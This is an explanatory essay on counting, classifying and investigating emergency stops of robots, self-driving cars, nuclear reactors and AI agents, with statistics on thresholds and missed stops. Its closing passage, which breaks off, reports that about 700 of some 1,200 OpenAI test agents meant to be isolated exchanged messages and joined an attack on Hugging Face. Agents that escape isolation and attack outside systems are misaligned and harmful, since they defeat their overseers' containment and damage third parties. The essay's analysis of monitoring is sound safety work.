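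Tests need a separate list, because testing the button on each of the 20 robots once a year would more than double the count, and a warehouse that skipped its tests would seem to have improved. The results still matter, and CCPS counts a safety device that fails a test as a near miss. Its example is an emergency shutdown valve that had jammed open because its Teflon lining had slowly deformed.

The hardest stops to classify are those that prevented anyone from finding out what would have happened. For example, a robot approaching a colleague may have been about to turn away. The warehouse could decide in advance that a robot creates a dangerous condition when it heads towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance, which is 1.4 metres at full speed. This rule will misclassify some stops, but in the same way every year. Staff should also know that nobody will blame them for a spurious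 stop made in good faith, or they may hesitate the next time.

The warehouse should keep protective stops out of this count too. If the scanner halts robots 200 times a year, a drop from 16 emergency stops to 8 would barely change the combined total.

### Missed stops

The log of stops leaves out cases where a robot nearly hit someone and nobody stopped it. To find these cases, the warehouse reviews a year of video from its ceiling cameras. It finds 10 dangerous conditions, more than the two a year assumed earlier. Someone stopped the robot in 6 of them but not in the other 4.

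The owner then trains the staff to recognise danger. The next year again has 10 dangerous conditions, but staff now stop the robot in 9 of them. The table also shows an alternative second year in which the training had no effect and the planner got worse.

| | First year | Second year, better staff | Second year, worse planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conditions | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Justified stops | 6 | 9 | 9 |
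| Missed stops | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Spurious stops and misuse | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All stops | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Stops per 1,000 robot-hours | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In both versions of the second year, the count of stops rises from 16 to 19, and 9 of the 19 are justified. The versions differ only in missed stops, which fall by three quarters in one and rise by half in the other. Counting the stops that happened therefore can't distinguish the two versions, even if the stops are sorted by whether they were justified.

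A falling count can mislead in the same way. If staff lost interest and stopped only 2 of the 10 dangerous robots, the total number of stops would fall to 12 and the number of missed stops would double to 8.

These numbers are small, so even the full table is weak evidence about the training's effect. If the staff stopped 15 of the 20 dangerous robots over the two years and their ability did not change, chance alone would put at least 9 of those stops in the second year about 15% of the time.

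In aviation, missed stops may greatly outnumber recorded ones. If the 3% figure mentioned earlier is roughly right, pilots who made 1,000 unstable approaches would abandon 30 landings and continue 970 that they should have abandoned. If they followed the rule twice as often, the airline would record 60 abandoned landings, and a manager who looked only at that count might think that flying had become more dangerous.

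CCPS describes a similar effect in near-miss programmes. Companies have found that an increase in reports soon after a programme starts is a good sign, because staff are noticing and reporting more. Better reporting can't explain an increase forever, and CCPS also treats a large or growing number of near misses as a warning. To tell whether near misses are increasing or staff are just reporting more of them, a company needs evidence that does not depend on how willing people are to report.

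Reviewers can't find missed stops by watching all 80,000 robot-hours of video, and if they watched a random tenth of it, they would have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the 10 dangerous conditions. Software could pick out every moment when a robot came close to a person, but it should use the ceiling cameras rather than the robots' own scanners, because a person the scanner failed to detect would also be missing from its records.

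Two reviewers can also search the selected video separately. If one finds 8 dangerous conditions, the other finds 5, and 4 appear on both lists, they have found 9 between them. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 8, so a reasonable guess is that the second reviewer's 5 are half of the total, which would be 10. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss the conditions that are hard to see.

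### California's disengagement reports

The closest thing to a long-running public stop count for an AI system comes from California, which since 2014 has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their "disengagements" every year. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), an announcement from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, describes these as occasions when a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. A disengagement stops the automated driving, but the car usually keeps moving under the human driver. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025.

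The reports have an event definition and an exposure measure, but the definition is very broad. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies had to report any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. The first has cautious drivers who take control 100 times, 10 of them because the system failed. The second company's drivers take control 20 times, each time because the system failed. The first company reports five times as many disengagements, even though its drivers met half as many system failures.

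The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. The reports also leave out cars that operate under a deployment permit, so they stop counting a company's miles when it moves its driving from testing to public service.

New rules, approved on 28 April 2026, drop disengagement reports because, according to the department, they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Stakeholders had asked for the change to avoid burdensome reporting of routine events. The department's criticism is right, even though companies had an interest in reporting less. But precautionary takeovers gave some information about situations that safety drivers did not trust the car to handle. The state could have kept the reports and required companies to sort them.

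Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary of the adopted rules, lists several things that companies must now report, depending on their permit and whether the car needs a driver:

- System failures that affect the car's ability to drive. The department explains that this covers only cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably.
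- Immobilisations. The department limits these to cars operating without a driver, and the definition refers to manual intervention, for example by a person who gets in and drives the car.
- Collisions.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours.

The department's February proposal also included miles travelled in both testing and deployment, and hard braking during tests. Braking counted as hard if the car slowed by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Hard braking is a useful measure because a sensor can detect it without anyone judging whether a takeover was necessary. The measure also includes some dangerous conditions that the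 car handled by itself. But a car may brake hard because another driver cut in front of it, so the measure counts difficult situations as well as mistakes.

The system-failure reports still depend on judgement. It is unclear whether a malfunction includes the software choosing a dangerous gap in traffic while the car's equipment works normally. The definition in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the text proposed in January, includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", which might cover such a decision. The company therefore has some freedom to decide which takeovers count. If the safety driver doesn't notice a failure, there is no takeover to report. Collision reports and police notices will reveal some of these missed failures, but probably few that end harmlessly.

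### What is missing for other AI systems

Most other AI systems have no agreed basic rules for counting stops. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field lacks trusted standards for monitoring methods and that it is often unclear what to measure.

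The term "AI incident" has no clear definition, and each public incident database uses its own criteria, so two databases can count the same events differently. Counts of stops can have the same problem. Developers also often do not know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them. A developer might therefore learn that customers had stopped its agent 50 times without knowing whether the agent had carried out 10,000 tasks or 10 million.

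Participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which is a poor way to find missed stops that did no visible harm. The software equivalent of the warehouse's video is a log of everything an agent did, but Rao and colleagues cite legal obstacles to sharing such logs, which may contain personal data. Participants were unsure what anyone should do once monitoring finds an anomaly.

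These findings come from workshop comments and published papers, so they show that practitioners want guidance, but not how well particular companies monitor their systems. Rao and colleagues also note that AI systems often behave differently on the same input. This makes stops harder to sort, because one replay cannot show what the agent would have done if nobody had stopped it. Staff could replay the task 20 times in a copy of the system with no access to real accounts. If the agent did something harmful in 8 of the replays, there was probably about a 40% chance that the stop prevented harm, provided that the copy was realistic.

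An organisation that runs its own agent can also look for missed stops by reading a random sample of the agent's logs. This can work better than sampling the warehouse's video if the mistakes are more common. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 100,000 purchases a year and staff stop it 20 times. Reviewers check 500 purchases at random and find 5 that staff should have stopped but didn't. That suggests about 1,000 missed stops in the year, with a plausible range of roughly 300 to 2,300. Even the low end of that range is about 15 times the number of stops in the log.

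## How a frequency target is set, and how it can mislead

Once the warehouse can count its stops and estimate the ones it missed, the owner will want to know how many are too many. A number can be a target, a threshold or a limit, and American nuclear power has an example of each.

A target is a number to aim for. In the early 2000s, the U.S. nuclear industry's goal for 2005 was one unplanned automatic shutdown per plant, according to Electricity Forum's *U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Retains Excellent Safety Rating*. A threshold is a number that requires someone to act. If a reactor has more than three unplanned shutdowns in roughly a year of operation, the regulator inspects it more closely. A limit is a number beyond which a plant may not keep operating. Every reactor has a limit on leakage from its cooling system, and a plant that exceeds it must shut down soon afterwards.

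The regulator also has thresholds for the leak rate, the first at 50% of the limit, so extra attention begins while the plant is still allowed to run. Confusing targets, thresholds and limits causes trouble. If the warehouse treated a threshold as a limit, it could close after a run of bad luck. If it treated the threshold as a target, managers might think anything just below it was good enough.

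### Scrams per 7,000 hours

A scram is a rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor, usually by inserting control rods that absorb neutrons. An automatic scram is a protective stop, and one that an operator starts by hand is an emergency stop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts both, as long as they were unplanned and the reactor was critical, meaning that its chain reaction was sustaining itself. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

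value = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in the last four quarters

A reactor that runs 80% of the time is critical for about 7,000 hours a year. The table shows the four bands and the number of scrams that would put a reactor in each if it ran nonstop for a year (8,760 hours).

| Value | Band | Scrams in 8,760 hours | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
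| 3.0 or less | Green | 0 to 3 | Normal performance | Routine inspections, and the company deals with problems itself |
| Above 3.0 | White | 4 to 7 | Outside the normal range, with slightly less safety margin | Extra inspection of the causes and remedies |
| Above 6.0 | Yellow | 8 to 31 | Much less safety margin | The regulator has to take specific action |
| Above 25.0 | Red | 32 or more | An unacceptable loss of safety margin | The most intensive oversight, which can include orders |

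The 3.0 threshold marks an unusually high value. NRC took each plant's highest recorded value and chose a round number that about 95% of plants stayed within. It preferred this to the common method of adding two standard deviations to the average, because a few bad plants can distort that result. If nine plants have one scram each and a tenth has 11, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 3. The threshold would then be 8, and a plant with seven scrams would pass.

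The Yellow threshold of 6.0 and the Red threshold of 25.0 are based more directly on danger. After a scram, the fuel still gives off heat, and if the cooling systems fail, the core may be damaged. Analysts raised the scram rate in risk models of various plants to see how the estimated frequency of core damage changed. They set the Yellow threshold where the estimate rose by one core-damage event per 100,000 years of reactor operation, and the Red threshold where it rose by one per 10,000 years.

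The NRC applies these numbers to every plant, although it acknowledges that the same value can mean quite different risks at different plants. It tested its indicators on 17 reactors that it had already judged by other means. The indicators generally separated the best reactors from the worst but were worse at identifying average ones, and some of the worst reactors had design problems that no indicator measured.

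A threshold based on what is normal can also go out of date. In the assessment for 2021, 91 of 93 reactors were in the top performance category, and GlobalSpec reported that only one of the other two missed it because of scrams. A threshold for an AI system could go out of date much sooner, because developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors.

### Three scrams at Callaway

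A reactor's band can depend on how many hours it runs. Three scrams in 8,500 critical hours give a value of 2.5, which is Green, while three in 6,000 hours give 3.5, which is White.

This affected Callaway, a reactor in Missouri. It tripped on 4 April and 27 September 2020, according to the News Tribune, and again at Christmas. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported that these three scrams, combined with unusually few critical hours, moved the plant into the second performance category. With three scrams, a reactor crosses the threshold only if it runs for fewer than about 6,900 hours, so Callaway would have stayed Green if it had run for 8,500.

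Dividing by hours is still right, since three scrams are a higher rate in a year with fewer operating hours. But the rate becomes erratic when there are few hours. One scram in 2,000 hours gives a rate of 3.5 per 7,000 hours, so a single event would make the plant White. The regulator therefore shows no value for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the four quarters. Likewise, a warehouse that opened in December should not publish an annual stop rate in January, because it has too few hours of operation.

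NRC staff explained at a public meeting in July 2021 that Callaway had operated safely in 2020 despite crossing the threshold, and that it would have an extra inspection once it had analysed the causes and prepared its corrections (O'Keefe (2021), in *Summary of Public Webinar with Ameren Missouri*). NRC's *Annual Assessment Letter for Callaway Plant* (2022) scheduled that inspection for the week of 14 March 2022, nearly 15 months after the third scram. This is slow, though inspectors also follow up each unplanned scram separately. An AI developer working at this pace might not inspect a model until after it had been withdrawn.

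### The dispute over manual scrams

NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) records that some people in the industry objected to counting manual scrams because they feared it would make operators less willing to shut a reactor down when they should. The pressure not to shut down would be greatest at a plant close to the threshold. At a reactor with three scrams in 8,500 hours, an operator would know that pressing the button would turn the indicator White.

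The industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead, without mentioning scrams. It defined these shutdowns as responses to abnormal conditions that were completed within 15 minutes of operators beginning to insert control rods or otherwise slow the reaction. Twenty-one reactors volunteered for a six-month trial of the new measure.

Both measures recorded the same eight events in the trial. But when the regulator's staff reviewed all 92 scrams that American plants had reported in 2000, they found 13 that the new measure would probably have missed (NRC 2002). A simple change to the guidance would have captured six of them, but nobody could find a simple and effective change for the other seven. The agreement in the trial was weak evidence because a measure that misses 14% of scrams still has about a 30% chance of catching all eight.

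The NRC kept the existing indicator, partly because the replacement did not solve the problem it was meant to solve. An operator who shut the reactor down quickly would still have added to the count. The 15-minute rule could also have given operators a new incentive to shut down slowly enough that the event didn't count.

The trial compared two ways of counting but did not measure whether operators ever hesitated, so the original fear remained untested. That fear is plausible, but an operator who expects the reactor to trip anyway gains nothing by waiting, because an automatic scram counts as much as a manual one. The temptation to wait arises when the operator thinks the plant might recover.

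Counting only automatic scrams, as the industry's own goal for 2005 did, would reverse the incentive. Operators would have a reason to shut down before the automatic system acted, which is usually safer than waiting too long. But a plant could then improve its figures by pressing the button just before each automatic trip, and the regulator would no longer see how often the plant's equipment failed. The regulator chose to count manual scrams too, which seems right for a body that mainly wants to know how often reactors get into trouble. A warehouse that mainly wants its staff to use the emergency stop might choose differently.

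### Other ways to stay under a threshold

People can also change what they do so that an event falls just outside the definition. A second indicator counts unplanned power changes of more than 20%, with a threshold of six per 7,000 critical hours. Under the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, a power reduction usually counts if it begins less than 72 hours after staff discover the problem. That period reflects how long staff typically need to assess a fault and prepare the repair. But a plant that would otherwise reduce power after 70 hours can usually avoid recording an event by waiting until the 73rd hour.

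To guard against this, plants must keep evidence of when they discovered the problem. A sudden deterioration that needs a rapid response also counts, no matter how long ago they found the original fault. For scrams, inspectors compare the number a plant reports with its separate event reports and check its critical hours, according to NRC (2024). These checks make it harder to misreport events, but they can't reveal a scram that an operator should have started but didn't.

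A third indicator counts scrams with complications, such as a loss of the pumps that normally supply the reactor with water. It turns White if a reactor has more than one such scram in four quarters. In April 2026, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) proposed that the regulator abolish this indicator. Riti argued that the main indicator already includes every complicated scram, that inspectors follow up all of them, and that the definition causes confusion. Four of the eight formal requests for clarification about indicators since 2022 concerned this one.

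Riti is right that the main count already includes complicated scrams, but it gives every scram the same weight. A reactor with two complicated scrams in 8,500 hours scores 1.6 on the main indicator, well within Green, while the third indicator would turn White. In NRC's test on past events, the third indicator identified every scram that the agency had considered significant enough for special analysis or inspection, where there was enough information to tell. If NRC abolishes this indicator, it will rely more on inspectors' judgement to identify serious events. That may be acceptable at a plant with resident inspectors, but few warehouses or AI developers have them.

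### Engine shutdowns and the line-stop cord

American aviation rules use a threshold that starts an inquiry. When airlines fly twin-engined aircraft on routes far from any suitable airport, section 121.374 of the federal aviation regulations requires them to track how often engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months. The thresholds are stricter for routes that go further from an airport:

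- 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours on routes up to 120 minutes from an airport.
- 0.03 on routes up to 180 minutes away, or 207 minutes in the North Pacific.
- 0.02 on routes beyond that.

An airline that exceeds its threshold must review its operations for common causes and systemic errors and report to the aviation authority within 30 days. It doesn't automatically lose permission to fly these routes.

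A small airline is much more likely than a large one to exceed the same threshold by chance. Suppose the engines really shut down 0.005 times per 1,000 hours, a quarter of the strictest threshold. An airline with five aircraft might fly 40,000 engine hours a year, so a single shutdown would give it a rate of 0.025 and trigger a review. This would happen in about 18% of years. An airline with 100 such aircraft would expect four shutdowns a year and would need 17 to exceed the threshold, which would almost never happen. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a review, but grounding the small airline would do much more.

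Fewer shutdowns are usually better for engines and reactors, but on Toyota's assembly lines, managers want workers to signal problems often. A worker who notices a loose part or a missing bolt pulls a cord to summon a team leader. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation. A pull causes little disruption and can prevent the same defect from recurring in hundreds of cars. If pulls become rare, managers may suspect that workers are hiding problems.

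The cord differs from an emergency stop because most pulls are requests for help, and the line can halt without putting anyone at risk. The warehouse could copy this by giving staff a separate button for calling a supervisor to check a robot. The owner could then hope for many requests and few dangerous conditions. If the warehouse counted requests and emergency stops together, any target for the total would work against one of those goals.

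### What chance does to small counts

The warehouse had 16 stops in 80,000 robot-hours, an average of four a quarter. Even if nothing changes, some quarters will have more than four and others fewer. If stops happen independently and at a constant average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each number:

chance of exactly k stops = average^k × e^(−average) ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. With an average of four stops per quarter, the chance of having none in a given quarter is e^(−4), or about 1.8%, and the chance of having nine or more is about 2.1%.

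If a warehouse's owner starts an inquiry whenever there are nine or more stops in a quarter, there will be a false alarm about once every 12 years. But a company with 25 such warehouses would have about two false alarms a year, and might wrongly conclude that two of its sites had become dangerous.

A high threshold avoids false alarms but also misses real changes. The table shows the chance of an inquiry in any one quarter.

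| Stops needed for an inquiry | Average still 4 | Average has risen to 6 | Average has risen to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 11% | 39% | 69% |
| 9 or more | 2% | 15% | 41% |
| 11 or more | 0.3% | 4% | 18% |

With a threshold of nine, the average could double and the owner would still, more likely than not, see nothing unusual that quarter. With a threshold of seven, the owner would notice the change sooner but would get a false alarm about every two years. If an inquiry takes a supervisor one afternoon, seven is the better choice. If crossing the threshold shuts the warehouse, the owner may prefer 11 and need some other way to notice a smaller deterioration.

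The same calculation suggests that Callaway's long outages made a false alarm more likely. If a reactor that averages one scram per 7,000 hours runs for 8,500 hours, it turns White after four scrams, which happens by chance about 3.5% of the time. If it runs for only 6,500 hours, three scrams are enough, and the chance rises to about 7%.

A year without stops is also weaker evidence of a low stop rate than it looks. If the true rate is r stops per 1,000 robot-hours, the chance of no stops in 80,000 hours is e^(−80r), which falls to 5% when r is about 0.037. Zero stops therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.04 per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, but the warehouse could still be averaging three stops a year. Dividing three by the hours observed gives approximately the same upper limit. To show in this way that an event happens less than once in a million robot-hours, the fleet would need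 more than 37 years without one.

### Updates and shared faults

The Poisson calculation assumes a constant rate, but an update to the planner can change the rate suddenly. Hours driven with the old version are then weak evidence about the new one. If the warehouse updates the planner every month, each version runs for about 6,700 robot-hours. A month without stops rules out only rates above about 0.45 per 1,000 hours, more than twice the old average of 0.2, so the new version could still be worse than the old one.

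The purchasing agent may be even harder to monitor, because the developer of its language model could update the model without telling the warehouse. The owner would then unknowingly average the stop rates of several different systems. Logging the model version with every stop would help, if the developer discloses it.

Shared faults break the other assumption, that stops happen independently. Suppose the warehouse's only stops come from faulty updates, each of which makes staff halt all 20 robots individually, and one such update arrives every five quarters on average. The average is still four robot stops a quarter, but the chance of nine or more in a quarter is about 18% instead of 2%, and the other 82% of quarters have none. An owner who expected independent stops would find most quarters reassuring and the rest alarming, although the rate of faulty updates never changed.

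Counting each faulty update as one event corrects the arithmetic but leaves far fewer events to learn from. Shared software also makes the 80,000 hours less informative than they seem. If the planner misjudges pallets wrapped in reflective film but the warehouse has never received one, all 20 robots have avoided that fault for the same reason. Running 200 robots in the same aisles would produce ten times as many hours but still wouldn't test the planner on reflective film. When the first such pallets arrive, every robot that encounters them could misjudge them.

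Any stop rate is limited in what it can show about AI systems, because copies of a model share their weaknesses. For each version, counting the different situations it has handled would be more informative than counting the hours it has run. But someone has to decide what makes two situations different, and there is no obvious way to do this for an agent that can use a browser.

### A target of zero

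If the target is zero emergency stops, staff will see pressing the button as a failure, and the easiest way to meet the target is not to press it. Zero is attractive because choosing any other number seems to mean accepting some danger, and it makes sense as an aspiration for injuries.

In the warehouse's first year there were 10 dangerous conditions, and staff stopped the robot in six of them. If six is the long-run average, the chance of a year without any justified stops is about 0.25%. If staff at one in every 20 similar warehouses have given up pressing the button, those warehouses will make up about 95% of the ones that report no justified stops in a year. If head office gives a prize for zero stops, it will nearly always go to a warehouse where staff no longer use the button.

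A report of zero emergency stops would be more reassuring if dangerous conditions were rare. Electricity Forum reported that, in each of the six years to 2002, more than half of American nuclear plants had no unplanned automatic shutdowns. Even in that industry, a target of zero would have been a poor way to judge individual plants. If every plant averaged 0.7 shutdowns a year, about half would miss the target in any given year by chance, though they were no worse than the others.

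### Targets that are harder to game

The owner can start from the level of harm that is acceptable at the warehouse, but a goal for injuries can't be turned into a single target for stops. Suppose there are 10 dangerous conditions and four missed stops a year, and one missed stop in 20 leads to an injury. The expected number of injuries is then 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 a year. If the owner wants to halve this, a better planner could do so by halving the number of dangerous conditions, which would reduce justified stops from six to three. Better-trained staff could also do so by halving the number of missed stops, which would increase justified stops from six to eight.

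It makes more sense to set a separate target for each kind of event that should become rarer. Each year, the warehouse could aim for no more than five dangerous conditions, one missed stop per ten dangerous conditions, and five spurious stops or cases of misuse. Justified stops would have no target. Separate targets also discourage staff from avoiding the button, since that would reduce spurious stops but increase missed ones.

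The target for missed stops is the hardest to check because there are few dangerous conditions. If staff stop only 60% of dangerous robots, they will still stop at least nine out of ten in about 5% of years. Drills would provide more evidence. A supervisor could steer a robot towards a dummy by remote control and record whether anyone pressed the emergency stop in time. In 60 drills a year, staff who respond 60% of the time would have almost no chance of reaching 90%.

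Nuclear plants already have an indicator like this. It measures how often staff correctly classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective measures for the public, in both drills and real events. The NRC expected about 60 such tasks a year at a typical plant and set the threshold at 90% success. A plant whose score is falling can raise it by holding more drills. Some NRC staff worried that this would make the score less meaningful, but the agency decided it wanted the extra practice, which also improves the plant's readiness.

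A plant could also exploit that indicator by coaching one good team and using it in every drill. Another indicator therefore tracks whether at least 80% of key emergency staff have taken part in a drill in the past two years. The warehouse would similarly need to test the night shift and new employees, and to hold drills without warning.

The 90% figure also shows how rough an official threshold can be. Inspection reports suggested 51 failures in 1,410 tasks, a success rate of about 96%. To allow for normal variation, NRC took the square root of the success rate, subtracted the resulting 9.7 percentage points to get 87%, and rounded up to 90%. It admitted that this method might not be rigorous. For 60 tasks at that success rate, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so 90% is a much more lenient threshold than NRC's reasoning implied. The threshold may still be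 sensible, since experts from the regulator, the states and the industry agreed on it, but it rests more on their judgement than on the statistics.

The count of stops should have both a lower and an upper threshold. If four stops are expected per quarter, zero is about as unlikely as nine or more, so either should lead to an inquiry. After nine, the supervisor would look for a fault in the planner or the scanners, and after zero, the supervisor would check whether the buttons work and whether staff still feel free to use them. The two thresholds together would cause a false alarm about once every six years.

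Staff will report honestly only if an inquiry doesn't threaten them. The NRC describes its scram value as "an indicator of performance rather than a criterion for regulatory action", but it also publishes each plant's colour, so a utility's managers will still want to avoid White. The warehouse's owner has more freedom, and can keep stop counts out of bonuses and league tables and have the inquiry ask first what the robots did and then who pressed the button.

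## What must be investigated after a stop

On 22 February 1983, operators were starting up Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey when the water level in its steam generators began to drop fast. They shut down the reactor by hand from 20% power. The NRC later recounted that the plant's review concentrated on why the operators had to do this and missed a more serious problem. According to a report in NRC files, the protection system had ordered an automatic shutdown about three seconds before the manual one, but neither of the two circuit breakers that should have carried it out had opened.

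The plant started up again, and on 25 February both breakers failed a second time. The operators scrammed the reactor by hand 25 to 30 seconds after the automatic signal. After NRC inspectors asked questions the next day, the staff went back to the computer printout of the first event, which had recorded the earlier failure. If someone had read it closely on 22 February, the staff could have repaired the breakers before the plant restarted.

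Opening either breaker would have cut the power to the magnets that hold up the control rods. If each breaker failed independently on one demand in 100, both would fail on one demand in 10,000, and on two demands in a row about once in 100 million, so a shared fault was far more likely than bad luck. The NRC explained that the automatic signal acted on each breaker only through a relay, which had stuck, while the manual signal also went to a separate coil. Twice before, a single breaker at Salem had failed to open because its relay stuck in the same way. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance, and notes that the agency had already warned plants about closely related problems.

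### The review that the regulator then required

In July 1983, the NRC sent every American nuclear plant *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, usually known as Generic Letter 83-28. (An "ATWS" is a disturbance in which a reactor should scram automatically and doesn't.) Operators of running reactors had 120 days to state under oath how far they met its demands. The letter required a post-trip review, so that before restarting, staff would have "fully understood" the causes of an unplanned shutdown and how the safety equipment had responded. Salem's first review had covered the causes but not the equipment. Plants also had to be able to record and recall enough data to diagnose a shutdown, and reactors of Salem's type had to send the automatic signal to the separate coil as well.

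NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* sets out what the regulator looked for in each plant's procedures. Before anyone authorises a restart, the review team should have:

- Worked out the root cause and the sequence of events.
- Taken near-term action to correct the cause.
- Confirmed that the major safety systems responded within their specified limits.
- Found no further safety concern, such as a cause that occurs much more often than expected.

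If any of these is missing, a separate committee has to assess the event. The team leader should be a senior licensed operator, and a second member an engineer trained to analyse how a reactor behaves in a disturbance. If either of them objects, the plant stays shut until the committee has reviewed the event. Staff also have to preserve the physical evidence and, where possible, compare the event with similar ones. At Salem, staff could have found the two earlier breaker failures this way.

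The regulator compiled these guidelines from the best procedures that plants had submitted, so they describe good practice but are not evidence that such reviews prevent accidents. They are also more lenient than the letter, because they let a plant restart without ever finding the cause of the stop if the committee is satisfied.

### Five questions

The Salem case suggests five questions that a post-stop review has to answer, whatever kind of system it deals with.

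| Question | Salem, 22 February 1983 | A warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| What dangerous condition existed? | The water level was falling rapidly | The robot was heading for a picker who was closer than its stopping distance |
| What triggered the stop? | An operator, three seconds after an automatic signal that had no effect | A colleague, after the scanner had failed to react |
| Did the stop work as designed? | The manual scram did, but the automatic one did not | The robot halted, but the log has to show how far it travelled first |
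| What failed upstream? | The control of the water level, and the maintenance of the relays | The planner's choice of route, and the scanner |
| Do other units share the fault? | Both breakers did, and other plants used similar ones | The other 19 robots use the same planner and the same kind of scanner |

The third question needs a measurement. A warehouse robot travelling at 2 metres per second should stop within 1.4 metres of the button press, including the 0.4 metres it travels before the brakes act. If the log shows 1.9 metres, the robot took 1.5 metres to brake instead of 1 metre. Its deceleration was 2² ÷ (2 × 1.5), or about 1.3 metres per second squared instead of 2, so its brakes have lost a third of their force. Nobody watching would have noticed, because the robot still stopped without hurting the picker.

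The hard part of the fourth question is knowing how far back to trace the cause. At Salem, a relay did stick, but that doesn't explain why two stuck at once. Poor maintenance explains it, and the owner can correct that. A useful rule is to keep asking why until the answer is something the owner or a supplier can change, and changing it would have prevented the event.

The fifth question, though last in the table, is the most urgent while the rest of the fleet is still moving. A supervisor can check within minutes whether the other robots are about to use the same aisle, but finding out why the planner produced a bad route takes longer.

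### Starting within 48 hours

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, requires employers at chemical plants to investigate every incident that resulted in, or could reasonably have resulted in, a catastrophic release of a highly hazardous chemical in the workplace (29 CFR 1910.119(m)). The investigation must start as soon as possible and no later than 48 hours after the incident, but the rule sets no deadline for finishing it.

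At least one member of the investigation team must know the process involved. If the incident involved a contractor's work, the team must include one of the contractor's employees. The report must include the date of the incident, the date the investigation began, a description of the incident, the contributing factors and any recommendations. The employer must resolve the recommendations, document how it did so, review the report with the staff whose work it concerns, and keep the report for five years.

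The words "could reasonably have resulted in" cover near misses, including many cases in which a stop prevented the release. In the warehouse, the same wording would cover the year's six justified stops and the four missed ones, because in each case a robot could have hurt someone. It would exclude the seven spurious stops and the three cases of misuse. But nobody can tell which kind a stop was without examining it, so the rule works only if someone quickly checks every stop.

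Two days is a generous limit for starting an investigation when the system is still running. At Salem, starting 48 hours after the first failure would have left about one day to find the fault before the second failure.

### Preserving the evidence from an AI system

Investigators could take Salem's breakers apart weeks later and find the worn relay. Much of the evidence from an AI system disappears unless someone has arranged to keep it. A reviewer of the purchasing agent would need:

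- The exact version of the model, its settings and the permissions it had.
- The instructions it received and everything it read, including web pages as they looked at the time.
- Every tool call, meaning each request to act through other software, and the response.
- Any alerts, and the time at which someone stopped it.

For a robot, the reviewer also needs the sensor data, which takes up much more space. If each of the 20 robots runs for about 11 hours a day on average and produces 5 megabytes a second while running, the fleet generates almost 4 terabytes a day. The warehouse could keep only the last ten minutes, continuously overwriting older data, and have the emergency stop lock that recording. Ten minutes from all 20 robots comes to 60 gigabytes. The recording should include the robots that nobody stopped, since they may share the fault, and the recorder needs its own battery in case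 the stop cuts the power.

The warehouse can't save a copy of the purchasing agent's language model, because it runs on the developer's servers. If the developer replaces the model the following week, the reviewer will be testing a different system. The warehouse could ask for a contract that requires the developer to keep the old version available for some months after a reported stop.

### Finding a cause when no part is broken

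If the version involved in the incident is still available, investigators can replay the incident repeatedly in an isolated copy to test explanations as well as show how likely harm was. Suppose the purchasing agent ordered the wrong batteries, and a reviewer suspects that misleading text on a supplier's website caused the mistake. The agent repeats the mistake in 8 of 20 replays with the original page and in 1 of 20 with the text removed. If the text made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

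Failing to reproduce a fault is much weaker evidence. If the agent makes the mistake once in 50 attempts, 20 replays will miss it about two thirds of the time. The reviewer would need about 150 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Replays are harder with robots. A reviewer can feed the recorded sensor data back into the planner, but once the planner steers differently, the recording no longer shows what the robot would have seen, and the reviewer has to rely on a simulation.

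A learned planner may also have no faulty component that anyone can find and replace, because its behaviour comes from a very large number of learned values acting together. The best available explanation may be the conditions under which it fails, for example that it misjudges pallets wrapped in reflective film when the light is behind them. That explanation is good enough if it predicts when the mistake will happen and if the mistake disappears once the conditions change. A review that concludes only that "the model made an error" has not found a cause, because it doesn't identify when the mistake will happen or what change would prevent it.

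The reviewer should check what the agent did against records that the agent could not have written or changed, such as the supplier's invoices and the bank's list of payments. The agent's own explanation of why it acted is useful as a suggestion to test by replay. A language model generates a fluent explanation in the same way as any other text, and it may have no access to what caused its choice.

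### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

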